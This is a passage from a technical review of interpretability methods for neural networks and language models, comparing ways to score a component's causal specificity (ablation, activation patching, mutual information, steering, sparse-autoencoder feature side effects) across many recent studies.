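That study also pushes the model equally far in random directions, to check that its results do not come from noise in general. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* argues that this control is too weak, because a random push of the same length does less damage downstream. It therefore adjusts the random push until it changes the output by the same amount as the original push, as measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. But two interventions matched in this way have the same average two-setting specificity by construction. S(x) measures only how much control a direction gives over the output, so a researcher still has to look at which tokens changed to find out whether the direction concerns language,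 say, or merely disrupts the model.

SAD weights values by how often they occur. Researchers can sample from that distribution by recording a component's activation on one prompt and inserting it while the model processes an unrelated prompt. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, lists this among the standard kinds of ablation. The other kinds insert a single value, such as the component's average or 0. Mueller says researchers generally consider 0 unprincipled unless the component is normally 0, as a sparse-autoencoder feature is.

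Choosing the donor prompts amounts to choosing the population in Waters's sense. In Mueller's example, a researcher uses two inputs that differ only in "manager" and "managers" to test how a component affects the choice between "is" and "are". Activations from general text would vary in many other ways, so the same component could get a very different score. Similarly, when a test swaps a random selection of internal variables between two inputs, Asiaee points out that the swap probability affects which claim is tested. Swapping each variable with a probability of 0.1 tests a claim about mild disturbances, while a probability of 0.5 tests a claim about severe ones.

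SAD gives low scores to features from sparse autoencoders because they are designed to be inactive most of the time. Suppose a feature is on for 1% of tokens, and turning it on always replaces one next token with another. Its specificity is 1 bit if "on" and "off" are weighted equally, but only 0.08 bits if they are weighted by how often they occur, as in SAD. The low score is appropriate for measuring how much the feature's variation contributes to the model's output overall, but it is misleading if the feature responds to a rare, dangerous kind of request and we want to know what would happen if someone turned it on.

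For REL, Weber required a change that a natural process could produce and that the organism could survive. The corresponding requirements for a network are that some realistic input produces the activation and that the model still works with it in place. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) uses a range that roughly meets the first requirement. To trace how a signal moves through a model, the study injects ten values that span three standard deviations either side of the signal's training-data average. A realistic range does not ensure that values are weighted by how often they occur, though. If the ten values are evenly spaced, four of them lie more than two standard deviations from the average, where a normal distribution would put less than 5% of cases.

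*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) similarly requires that the model still works. It looks for the intervention that changes a behaviour most without lowering the model's results on other tests by more than a set amount. The study finds that the usable range depends on the behaviour, the direction, the layer, the model and the accepted loss of capability, so limits taken from one feature can't simply be applied to another. Someone also has to decide how much loss is acceptable, much as Weber's criterion depended on a judgement about normal functioning.

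Even when every component's activation is within its own range, the model may not be able to handle the combination. If a researcher copies one head's activation from a prompt about cooking into a prompt about law, the head takes a value it has taken before, but the model as a whole may be in a state that no prompt would produce. Weber's biological test has the advantage here, because a cell with a mutated gene either survives or does not.

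### Averaging over prompts and pooling them

A researcher who has computed S(x) for many prompts can average the results. The average treats the prompt as known, so it measures how much control someone would have who could read the prompt before setting the component. Alternatively, one can first combine the outputs across prompts for each setting,

p(y | do(a)) = Σ p(x) p(y | x, do(a)),

and then compute a single score. This pooled score measures the control of someone who sets the component without knowing the prompt.

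Suppose a component has two settings, one giving "yes" and the other "no", and the answers are swapped on half the prompts. S(x) is 1 bit on every prompt, so its average is also 1 bit. When the prompts are pooled, each setting gives "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, so the score is 0. The calculation is the same as for the staircase light, with the prompt as the other switch.

Pooling can never give the higher score if the settings are independent of the prompts. The setting then carries no information about the prompt, so its information about the prompt and output together equals its average information about the output once the prompt is known, I(Y; Â | X). The setting can't carry more information than that about the output alone. The two scores can differ even without opposite effects, but pooling doesn't always lower the score. If a component switches a model between English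 and French, its settings might give "cat" or "chat" on one prompt and "dog" or "chien" on another. The pooled score is still 1 bit because the four words are different.

The independence condition fails if researchers only record natural activations, because the prompt influences both the activation and the output. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) compares an observational score with an interventional one. The observational score divides each neuron's activations into eight groups of equal size and measures how much knowing the group reduces uncertainty about whether the prompt concerns computer networks. The interventional score measures how much the log-probability of the correct answer falls when the neuron is set to zero. The two scores can disagree because a neuron's activation may reliably reflect the subject of the prompt without affecting the answer.

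Effects can also cancel in an average when the outcome is a signed quantity. Many studies use the difference between a model's scores for a correct token and an incorrect one. If a component raises that difference by 2 on some prompts and lowers it by 2 on equally many others, its average effect is 0. S(x) is never negative, so its values cannot cancel, but an average of 0.1 bits could still come from a small effect on every prompt or from 1 bit of control on one prompt in ten. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) copies the activations of attention heads between "high-count" and "low-count" prompts and reports the two directions separately, because the average can be good even when the result in one direction is weak.

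The choice of prompts also limits what a score can establish about a component's role. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) ablated each of 144 attention heads on a copying task. The ranking of the heads was almost the same on new prompts (a rank correlation of 0.974). The five heads with the largest effects averaged 0.412 nats (like bits, but with natural logarithms), compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. But the five heads also affected an arithmetic task, and their effect on copying was only 0.139 nats larger, a difference within the range for random heads. In Woodward's terms, these heads are causes of copying but may not be specific to it in the sense of having only one effect. A high S(x) on copying prompts could not settle this, because it measures range of influence on those prompts and not effects on other tasks.

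Any average also has sampling error, and Asiaee gives a simple way to bound it for scores between 0 and 1. Dividing S(x) by log₂ n gives such a score, as long as the researcher runs all n settings on every prompt. For a component with four settings, 738 independently chosen prompts (2,952 runs) are enough to estimate the average S(x) to within 0.1 bits with 95% confidence. This holds only if the researcher fixes the number of prompts in advance. Many researchers instead check their results as they go and stop when the results seem clear. Asiaee provides wider intervals that remain valid in that case.

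### Grouping the outputs

The full vocabulary is the most detailed outcome for a single step, but many of its distinctions don't matter. A model may have separate tokens for the same word with and without a capital letter, and S(x) treats a component that chooses between them exactly like one that chooses between "yes" and "no". A researcher who cares about meaning has to group the tokens first. As with the effects of DNA, grouping can change the ranking, because it lowers some scores more than others:

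| Outcome | Selector A | Switch B |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the four tokens | 1.15 bits | 1 bit |
| Token 1 or any other | 0.44 bits | 1 bit |
| Tokens 1 and 2 together, or 3 and 4 together | 0.53 bits | 0 |

The middle row is like testing only whether the model gets the right answer. This common test favours switches because it doesn't measure a selector's control over which wrong answer the model gives.

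A few tokens may account for most of the score. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* examined how a model's next-token distribution changes when the prompt reveals the user's identity. In the samples the researchers inspected, which had large changes, the top 20 tokens accounted for over 90% of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. These tokens were mostly the beginnings of words for things associated with the identity, not function words such as "the". Twenty tokens are few enough to group by hand, but choosing the groups after seeing which tokens changed would favour the components that changed them. It is better to fix the groups on one set of prompts and compute the scores on another.

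A single token may also be too short an outcome. The study of personalization measured only the next token because generating full responses for every layer would have taken a lot of compute. A component that determines whether a reply is polite or rude might have no effect on its first word and so score zero. Another component might score above zero because it changes the first word, even though the model still gives the same answer.

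The outcome can also be an activation inside the model. Mueller studied a feature in Pythia 70M, a small language model, that helps it continue sequences such as "1, 2, 3". Earlier researchers had looked for components that affected the choice of next token, and found this feature but not what produced it. Mueller instead used the feature's own activation as the effect and found a chain in which some features detect particular numbers, later ones detect lists of numbers, and still later ones detect increasing sequences. A component early in such a chain may have high specificity for the next link but very little for the model's answer. Including every such link would make an explanation too long to read, as Mueller notes, so researchers who find missed causes this way must again choose which ones to include.

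### Choosing components and dealing with backups

Neurons, heads and features are different ways of dividing the same network, and a specificity ranking depends on which one a researcher uses. The problem is especially clear with sparse autoencoders, because training can yield one broad feature or several narrow ones, depending on the researcher's choices. This effect is called feature splitting. Suppose a sparse autoencoder represents selector A as four on/off features, one for each token. Together they do exactly what A did, but none can score more than 1 bit, so none can outrank switch B.

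In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether a network has one true set of parts for researchers to find, an assumption that makes feature splitting look like an error. They compare a network with an organism, which biologists can study as molecules, cells or organs, and suggest judging a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. This is reasonable advice for explaining a network, but it means that specificity scores can be compared only within one division. Comparing an attention head with a single neuron is like comparing a gene with a single base, because the head has far more states to vary.

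Even within one division, a component's score depends on what the others are doing. Mueller warns that interventions on one component at a time systematically miss causes when several are each sufficient for the effect, as with the two doorbell buttons. In a network, a backup component may also respond to the intervention itself. Suppose a head chooses between two names, and a later head restores the original name whenever someone changes that choice. The first head then scores 0, but it scores 1 bit if the researcher holds the later head at its value from an unmodified run. The score of 0 correctly measures the effect of changing that head alone, and the score of 1 bit measures what the head contributes when nothing compensates for it.

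This happens in GPT-2 small, an early language model that researchers often use for such experiments. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Some of the model's attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output, and others serve as backups. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) ranks all 144 heads with two measures of their effect, one that includes interactions with other active heads and one that doesn't. Four backup heads rank between 4th and 12th without those interactions, and between 15th and 128th with them.

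Switching off the other heads would reveal what the backup heads do, but it would hide the role of other heads in the same study that detect repeated names, because these have almost no effect unless certain later components are active. No single background is therefore right for every head. A researcher can average S(x) over several backgrounds, as with the staircase light, but then has to decide how to weight them.

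## Mutual information measured in layers and neurons

Few researchers have computed a score like S(x), which relates a component's settings to the model's output distribution. Most studies that measure mutual information inside a network either record effects on the next layer instead of on the output, or observe components without setting them.

### Effective information in very small networks

*Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (2020) was an early attempt to measure mutual information between layers. Simon Mattsson, Eric Michaud and Erik Hoel set each neuron in a layer independently and at random, with every activation equally likely, and measured how much information the next layer carried about those settings. This is effective information, the measure with INF weights, applied to a whole layer. They divided each neuron's range into bins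 because activations are continuous.

For a single connection from one neuron to a sigmoid neuron, whose output follows an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, the score peaks at a weight of about 2.72. A much larger weight pushes the output close to 1 for almost any input, so changing the input has little effect. The height of the peak depends on the number of bins, as the score of the sliding control did.

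They trained networks on two standard tasks. The first was to identify the species of an iris from four measurements, using layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 neurons. The second was to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, using layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 neurons. To keep the second network small, they shrank the images from 28 × 28 pixels to 5 × 5 and left out the digits 5 to 9. In three runs of each task, effective information changed most while the network's error was falling fastest. It was mostly flat once the network began to overfit, that is, to improve on its training examples but not on new ones.

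Mattsson and colleagues also compared the layer's score with its sensitivity, the sum of the scores of its connections measured one at a time. They called the difference degeneracy, because a layer loses information when several inputs have overlapping effects on the same neurons. Many layers gained sensitivity early in training and degeneracy later. Extra layers that the digit task didn't need hardly changed in sensitivity or degeneracy.

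The method is impractical for larger networks. With eight bins per neuron, six neurons have 262,144 (8⁶) joint states and thirty have about 10²⁷. With ten million random samples, the estimate converged only in layers of six neurons or fewer. A score for a whole layer also doesn't rank the neurons in it. Five years later, Hoel cited these results when he proposed interpretability as a use for his revised theory of causal emergence.

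### Ranking neurons for pruning

Ferianc, Sankaran and colleagues (2021), in *On Causal Inference for Data-free Structured Pruning*, adapted the method to rank individual neurons for pruning, which means removing neurons so that a network is smaller and needs less computation. They fed normally distributed random numbers into the network and let the effects pass through all the layers. For each connection, they estimated the mutual information between the activations at its two ends, using 5,000 samples and 32 bins per neuron. They added up the scores of each neuron's incoming connections and removed the neurons with the lowest totals.

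They describe this as causal inference, because all the information must come from the noise they injected. But they set only the network's input, so the connection scores are interventional only in the first layer. Deeper in the network, two neurons in successive layers may both respond to the same part of the input. This common cause makes them share information even if the weight between them is zero. The totals also leave out a neuron's outgoing connections, so a neuron could rank highly without affecting the output.

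Ferianc and colleagues tested the ranking on 24 small networks with one to three hidden layers. Half classified photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and half read house numbers (SVHN). Pruning by the ranking generally raised error less than the rival methods did, which included pruning at random and removing the neurons with the smallest weights. The advantage was clearest when they removed few neurons, and they call the improvements "marginal". Once the limit on pruning reached about 70%, error rose with every method.

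The ranking did worse on MNIST. They attribute this to the intervention distribution, because MNIST images are mostly zeros and don't resemble normally distributed noise. The ranking also got worse as networks got deeper. In the first layer of their largest CIFAR-10 networks, it had a correlation of 0.86 with a ranking by weight size, so the information measure may have added little there.

Successful pruning shows that a network can work without its low-scoring neurons, but not that the high-scoring ones explain its answers. Either of the two doorbell buttons could be removed without silencing the bell, even though on some days that button is the one that rings it. Pruning also tests only how removing neurons affects overall accuracy. A cell stops making RNA if it loses either its polymerase or its DNA, so a removal test couldn't distinguish the DNA, which selects the RNA's sequence, from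 the polymerase, which every sequence needs.

### Explaining a classifier through its inputs

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, measured effects on the output over a range of settings, but they varied aspects of the input image instead of parts of the network. They trained a second network to generate realistic images from a few independent factors, and to give some of those factors as much influence as possible over the classifier they wanted to explain.

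The researchers measured influence with Ay and Polani's information flow. The factors are independent and have no causes in common with the classifier's output, so information flow equals ordinary mutual information. They could therefore estimate it by drawing factors at random and recording the classifier's probabilities.

For a classifier that distinguishes 3s from 8s, changing one factor turned one digit into the other and changed the classifier's answer. The other seven factors controlled style, such as slant and thickness, and did not change the answer. For a classifier of t-shirts, dresses and coats, two factors had large information flows and four had small ones. Training rewarded this gap, which partly explains it, so a better check was to replace one factor at a time with a random value. Accuracy fell considerably when either of the two influential factors was replaced and barely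 changed for the rest.

Because the second network learns to produce images like those in the data, the interventions stay close to the classifier's normal inputs. This is much harder to achieve when copying activations between prompts. However, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues treat the classifier as a black box, so their scores identify what it responds to in an image but not which neurons are responsible.

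### Predicting interventions from observations

Recording activations takes much less computation than intervening on every component, so an observational ranking would be useful if it predicted the effects of interventions. Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, tested this on small networks trained with biased data. They measured how much each neuron's activation revealed about either the correct answer or a protected attribute, such as a person's sex. Some neurons might be informative only in combination, so they measured how much information each neuron added to different sets of other neurons in its layer and used the highest value as its score. They scored each outgoing connection by multiplying the neuron's score by the size of the connection's weight.

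They gave two reasons why such scores might fail. A neuron could carry a lot of information about a person's sex but have outgoing weights of zero, so removing it would change nothing. Another neuron could carry no information about sex but control whether information from elsewhere reaches the output.

In networks with a single hidden layer of three neurons, cutting a connection with a higher score tended to reduce accuracy or bias more, though the size of the effect varied a lot. On artificial data, gradually weakening the parts that carried the most information about the attribute relative to information about the answer reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by 2. Some of this success may come from the weights, which are part of the score.

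The relationship was very weak in a network with five hidden layers of six neurons, trained on MNIST. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that cutting one connection has little effect in such a large network. If so, the relationship would probably be even weaker in a language model, which has far more than thirty hidden neurons.

Observational rankings may work better for choosing groups of components. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) ranked the attention heads of several language models by how synergistic their activity was. They recorded the size of each head's output while the model wrote 100-token answers, then estimated synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads. They analyzed pairs because a full decomposition over all the units is intractable, as *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in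 information decomposition* (2026) points out.

Ablating heads from most to least synergistic changed the output distribution more than ablating them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also lowered scores on mathematics problems more than adding it to random heads or to the most redundant ones. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues take these results as evidence that synergistic components are computationally important. The heads' position in the network could also explain the results, because the synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers. Comparing them with random heads from the same layers would help separate the effect of synergy from that of position.

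### Ablation against information gain in five language models

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* compares two rankings of the same neurons, one based on intervention and one on observation. Md Abdul Kadir and colleagues gave five language models a short record containing a website's domain name and its IP address (the number that identifies a computer on the internet), then asked for one of the two. The answer was in the prompt, so the models didn't need to know anything about the website.

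To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers first set each head's output to zero and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer's first token fell. They then tested the leading heads by copying activations between prompts, and kept those that mattered more for this task than for three others, including arithmetic and explaining what "IP" stands for. They also discarded heads whose activations responded only to networking vocabulary. This left one to nine heads per model, out of 128 to 1,152.

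A "neuron" in this study is one of the numbers in a head's output. The researchers ranked the neurons in the selected heads by the two scores described earlier: how much ablation lowered the correct answer's log-probability, and the information gain about the type of prompt.

Kadir and colleagues also trained a simple detector to recognise network questions from the activation of the top neuron in the ablation ranking. They scored it by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen network question a higher score than a randomly chosen question of another kind. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. They then tested the same detector on records from a different source.

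| Model | Heads selected | Top neurons in the two rankings | AUC of top ablation neuron | Same detector, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 | Same neuron | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | Different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | Same head, different neurons | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5 | Same head, different neurons | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2 | Same head, different neurons | 0.969 | 0.463 |

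The two rankings agree on the top neuron in only one model. That model had nine heads to choose from, so the match is unlikely to be luck. Agreement on the head alone is weaker evidence, because Qwen3-8B had only one selected head, which both rankings had to put first, and Gemma-4-E2B had only two.

The rankings disagree partly because one concerns the answer and the other the type of question, and not only because one comes from observing and the other from intervening. For a cleaner comparison, one could measure each neuron's mutual information with the next token twice, first with its natural activations and then with activations set independently of the prompt.

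Comparing only the top neurons may also exaggerate the disagreement. Information gain about a yes-or-no label can't exceed 1 bit, and if several neurons come close to that limit, small random variations in the data will determine which one ranks first. Kadir and colleagues suggest that several neurons carry overlapping versions of the same signal, and that researchers could test this by ablating neurons together. Correlating the complete rankings would show whether the methods broadly agree.

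In Qwen3-8B, the ablation ranking itself may be unreliable. The model gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.9999, so removing one of the head's 128 neurons could hardly have made a difference. The top-ranked neuron may have come first by chance. A detector using that neuron had an AUC of 0.665, close to the average of 0.633 for neurons drawn at random from the same head, although a detector using the whole head was perfect.

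The better ranking depends on what one wants to predict. Ablation directly measures the effect of removing a neuron, and information gain would have found the most important neuron by that standard in one of five models. Information gain is the more natural guide for recognising network questions from a neuron's activation, but it's unclear whether it works better, because the researchers also trained detectors on the top information-gain neurons but reported no separate scores for them. In Qwen3.5-4B, both methods ranked the same neuron first, so its perfect score applies to both.

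That neuron's AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.535 on the new source, so the detector was unreliable there even though the rankings agreed. In three other models, the single-neuron detector did worse than chance. Detectors that used all the neurons in the selected heads still had an AUC of at least 0.971.

Observation can also miss a cause. In a further test, the researchers added a field to each record giving the number of seconds a computer may store the address, then asked for that number. In Gemma-4-E4B, the detector built on whole heads classified none of the 200 prompts as network questions. But copying the same heads' activations into prompts that asked about something else raised the log-probability of the correct number by 2.54 nats, roughly a thirteenfold increase in probability, compared with 0.09 nats for randomly chosen heads. The heads were carrying the number, but the detector had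 been trained on questions about domain names and IP addresses and did not detect the new pattern.

Studies of steering have also found that informative heads can be poor targets. In *COMPASS* (2026), steering the heads whose activations best distinguished correct from incorrect reasoning brought little or no improvement and sometimes made results worse. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) found that, on 512 test problems, heads chosen for how well their activations separated contrasting examples had no consistent advantage over randomly chosen heads. *COMPASS* proposes choosing heads by how much their contribution shifts the model's next-token scores, which is closer to a measure of specificity.

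### Predicting how far the output moves

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have computed mutual information under intervention for a language model's components over a range of settings. The Jensen–Shannon comparisons described earlier cover only two settings. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) also comes close, by predicting how far the output distribution moves when someone adds a multiple of a direction to a model's activations.

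Moving along the direction changes each token's logit (its raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities). They define the direction's capacity, σ, as the standard deviation of these changes per unit of movement, with each token weighted by its probability. Adding the direction at strength *a* should then change the output by a KL divergence of about ½*a*²σ² nats. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this prediction closely matched the measured divergence for 64 random directions at 14 strengths.

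The same reasoning gives an approximation to S(x). If someone moves the activations along a direction by several small amounts, the output for each amount a lies about ½(a − ā)²σ² from the average output, where ā is the average amount. Averaging over the settings gives

S(x) ≈ ½ Var(a) σ² nats.

For example, a direction with a capacity of 0.2, moved by −2 and +2 equally often, scores about 0.08 nats, or 0.12 bits. The network and the prompt determine σ, while the intervention distribution determines Var(a). So for small changes, any distributions with the same variance give the same ranking of directions. If the researcher instead lets each direction vary as much as it naturally does, a low-capacity direction can score higher than a high-capacity one by varying more. The approximation must fail for large changes, because S(x) can't exceed the entropy of the settings.

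Most directions had little capacity. The output was sensitive mainly to about 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or roughly 1% of those available. These directions changed with the context, so a ranking made on one prompt may not hold on another. Shafran and Geva also found that probes often pick out directions with little effect on the output. When they restricted the probes to high-capacity directions, steering improved by 17% to 118%, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell by only 3%.

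Capacity measures how much the output changes, but promoting a particular concept also requires making the right tokens more likely. Shafran and Geva therefore multiply capacity by two other factors, alignment and responsiveness. Alignment measures whether the direction raises the scores of the concept's tokens relative to others, and a badly aligned direction can suppress the concept it is meant to promote. Responsiveness measures how easily the concept's total probability p can change. It equals √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 but only 0.01 when p is 0.9999. This may be why ablating single neurons in Qwen3-8B was so uninformative, because small changes barely affect the probability of an answer that is already almost certain.

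## Targeted and side effects of sparse-autoencoder features

Capacity and S(x) both measure how much an intervention changes a model's output, but not whether it changes only what was intended. For example, a feature that makes a model more polite might also make it change the subject. Woodward's ideal of one cause with one effect excludes such side effects. Researchers who steer a model with a sparse-autoencoder feature usually hope the feature comes close to this ideal on any prompt. Several studies from 2026 tested whether features do, by adjusting them and recording what else changed.

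### Change in the target against change elsewhere

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measures "causal specificity" as a ratio:

specificity = change in the target / average absolute change in everything else.

A score of 1 means that the intervention changed its target only as much as it changed the average non-target. If only the target changes, the score is infinite.

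The ratio requires knowing what a feature's target is, so Bal used a toy model small enough to check the targets. It receives 32 signals, most of them zero at any moment, compresses them into 8 activations and is trained to reconstruct all 32 from them. The trained model kept the 22 most important signals and dropped the other 10. Bal then trained sparse autoencoders with 128 features on the 8 activations and paired each signal with the learned feature whose direction matched it best. Bal measured the match by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, ignored the sign, and counted a signal as recovered if the cosine was at least 0.90.

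In the ablation test, Bal presented one signal alone, set its paired feature to zero, and compared the drop in the signal's reconstruction with how much the other signals moved on average. In the steering test, Bal left the signal out and forced its feature on. Bal ran both tests on an autoencoder that allows 4 features to be active at once and on a deliberately worse one that allows 13. A later re-audit retrained both autoencoders under settings that make the results exactly repeatable.

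| | 4 active, first audit | 13 active, first audit | 4 active, re-audit | 13 active, re-audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median ablation specificity | 168.8 | 0 | 133.8 | 68.3 |
| Median steering specificity | 149.9 | 21.4 | 37.7 | 16.9 |
| Paired features that never fired for their signal | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 3 of 18 |

Ablating a feature that never fires changes nothing, so its score is 0. According to Bal's abstract, up to 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 bar never fire. But 77% is 17 of all 22 pairs, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed. The re-audit includes only pairs that passed, both in its figure of 3 of 18 (17%) and in its medians. This partly explains why the worse autoencoder's median rose from 0 to 68.3. That autoencoder also changed a great deal in retraining. It recovered 82% of the 22 signals, up from an average of 11% in earlier training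 runs, so the re-audit was closer to a test of a different autoencoder than to a repeat of the same test.

In the re-audit, every feature that passed the bar but never fired for its matched signal pointed in the opposite direction from that signal, and passed only because the matching ignored the sign of the cosine. For example, signals 1 and 8 point in almost exactly opposite directions in the toy model (cosine −0.9998), and the better autoencoder learned one feature for both, pointing along signal 1. A learned feature can't go below zero in normal operation, so this one fires for signal 1 and stays at zero for signal 8. It still matched signal 8 with an absolute cosine of 0.9997.

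When Bal forced the same feature to a negative value, signal 8 rose with a steering specificity of 310. All five features of this kind scored 0 on ablation and between 143 and 310 on steering. The scores differ because ablation sets the feature to zero, where it already was, while steering sets it to a negative value, which the autoencoder never produces. Anyone scoring such a feature therefore has to decide whether to count negative values, just as Weber had to decide whether to count changes to tRNA that no cell makes.

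The scores were far lower in a real model. Bal wrote prompts for 83 concepts, such as astronomy and beekeeping, and tested a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small. Only seven concepts had a matching feature, even with the matching threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of those features never fired. The median specificity was 1.63 for ablation and 2.23 for steering, and both confidence intervals extended below 1. Seven features are too few to establish much, and the concept directions were also estimates. The toy results are limited too, because Bal audited only one training run of each autoencoder and presented signals one at a time. They don't show how the features behave when several are active.

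### How the ratio differs from mutual information

Bal's ratio compares the effects of one change on many variables, while mutual information under intervention compares the effects of many settings on one variable. The two measures can therefore rank features in opposite orders. Suppose that feature P can only be on or off and affects only its target. Feature Q has four settings, each of which gives the target a different level, but it changes the average non-target variable a tenth as much as the target. P has an infinite ratio and 1 bit of mutual information, while Q has a ratio of 10 and 2 bits.

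The ratio can also overstate how specific an intervention is, because it averages over all the bystanders. If an intervention moves its target and one other signal equally and leaves the remaining 30 alone, the average bystander moves 1/31 as much as the target, so the ratio is 31. The ten signals that Bal's toy model dropped add to this problem because their reconstructions can hardly move. If they did not move at all, leaving them out of the average would lower every finite ratio by about a third.

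Mutual information has the opposite weakness in the toy model, where the outputs are exact numbers. If a bystander always moves a thousandth as much as the target, the feature's setting can be inferred equally well from either, so both get the same number of bits. This matters less for a language model's next token, since a tiny change in probabilities adds only a tiny fraction of a bit. The variation of information doesn't help with side effects, because it also concerns a single effect.

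S(x) can miss side effects even when it covers the whole output. Suppose one feature changes only the tone of a reply about cooking, making it polite or rude. Another feature also changes the subject, so the reply is either polite and about cooking or rude and about law. Each feature has two equally likely settings.

| Effect | Feature that changes tone | Feature that changes tone and subject |
|---|---|---|
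| Tone | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Subject | 0 | 1 bit |
| Whole reply | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two features get the same score when the effect is measured on the whole reply. Scoring the intended effect and each likely side effect separately would distinguish them, as would Bal's ratio.

### How overlapping features spread an effect

Side effects can arise just because features point in similar directions. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) analyses an idealised model in which an activation is a sum of feature directions of length 1, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Later parts of the model read a feature's strength from how far the activation extends along that feature's direction. Adding δ to the strength of feature j therefore changes the reading for feature k by δ times the cosine of the angle between their directions. If the cosine is 0.3, adding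 10 to one feature's strength adds 3 to the other's reading.

Miller and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the model's output can differ from the result of a perfectly isolated intervention. Averaged over features, the limit grows with δ² and with the average squared cosine between features. It therefore guarantees small side effects when features overlap little, but doesn't imply large ones when they overlap a lot.

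Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more features than activations. The Welch bound implies that, for d features in m dimensions, the squared cosines between a feature and all the others add up to at least d/m − 1 on average. For Bal's 128 features in 8 dimensions, the total is at least 15, which corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.34. The proof assumes that the model uses every feature, but a real sparse autoencoder uses only the strongest few, so many small overlaps may do no harm.

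Miller and colleagues tested whether less overlap helps by training autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B with different penalties on overlap, then adjusting the model to work with each autoencoder. They found 12 features that stand for men's first names and replaced one name's feature with another's in 30 mathematics word problems, testing all 3,960 combinations. The new name appeared in the answer 62.2% of the time without a penalty and 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty. Accuracy on the problems hardly changed.

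They also measured how much else the swap changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the features active in the normal answer and those active in the altered one. A lower divergence is better, because an ideal swap would change only the name. The strongest penalty reduced the divergence from 0.222 to 0.214, but the two weaker penalties raised it to 0.254 and 0.235. The evidence that overlap causes the side effects is therefore mixed. Each autoencoder also had its own set of name features, which may have affected the results. A person's name has no bearing on the arithmetic, so this was an easy test of whether reasoning survives an intervention.

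Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, looked for the same connection in 300 features from each of four unmodified models: GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Duan added each feature's direction to the activations at the last token of Wikipedia passages and counted how many features in a later layer changed by more than a set amount. In GPT-2 small, the best single predictor of this count was how closely a feature's direction resembled its nearest neighbours, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Pythia and Llama, it was the size of the feature's direct effect on the model's token scores, which may partly reflect that a stronger intervention disturbs more of the model in general. Overlap is thus one source of side effects, and its importance varies between models.

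### The same feature in different contexts

A feature with a single effect on each prompt would still be a poor control if that effect changed from one prompt to the next. Duan measured this with a stability score, based on the cosine between the change in all the token scores in each context and the average change across contexts. The main version averages the absolute values of these cosines, so a feature that pushes the output in exactly opposite directions on different prompts still counts as stable.

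Duan then trained a simple statistical model to predict stability and side effects from properties that can be computed without intervening, such as how crowded a feature's direction is and how often the feature is active together with others. Duan steered on new passages with features the model predicted would be clean or messy. "Collateral" in the table is the number of disturbed features divided by the size of the effect on the token scores.

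| Model | Stability: clean, messy | Collateral: clean, messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610, 0.538 | 3.49, 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879, 0.803 | 0.68, 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174, 0.214 (not significant) | 0.43, 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220, 0.212 (not significant) | 0.21, 0.28 |

The predictions were better than chance in every model, but clean features did better on both measures only in GPT-2, where the difference in collateral is not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. Each group had only 25 to 32 features, and Duan used a single steering strength except in a further check on GPT-2.

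The low stability of features in the two larger models matters more for ranking than the gap between clean and messy. A cosine of 0.2 means only 4% of a change's squared length lies along the average direction, so nearly all of such a feature's effect on a given prompt is particular to that prompt. The levels are hard to compare between models because Duan used the same multiple of the feature's direction in all four, regardless of the usual size of each model's activations.

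Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied this variation in more detail in Gemma 2 2B. They removed each feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active, recorded how the token scores changed each time, and classified the pattern of changes. They used three types of autoencoder and two groups of features. One group helps the model recall which country a city is in. The other is active in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, applying a made-up rule or translating a word. The table combines the three autoencoders and leaves out features with fewer than eight usable contexts.

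| Pattern of effects across contexts | Factual features | Copying, rule and translation features |
|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 25 (0.2%) | 3 (1%) |
| Opposite directions, or several separate ones | 26 (0.2%) | 0 |
| Mixtures of a few directions | 2,032 (19%) | 3 (1%) |
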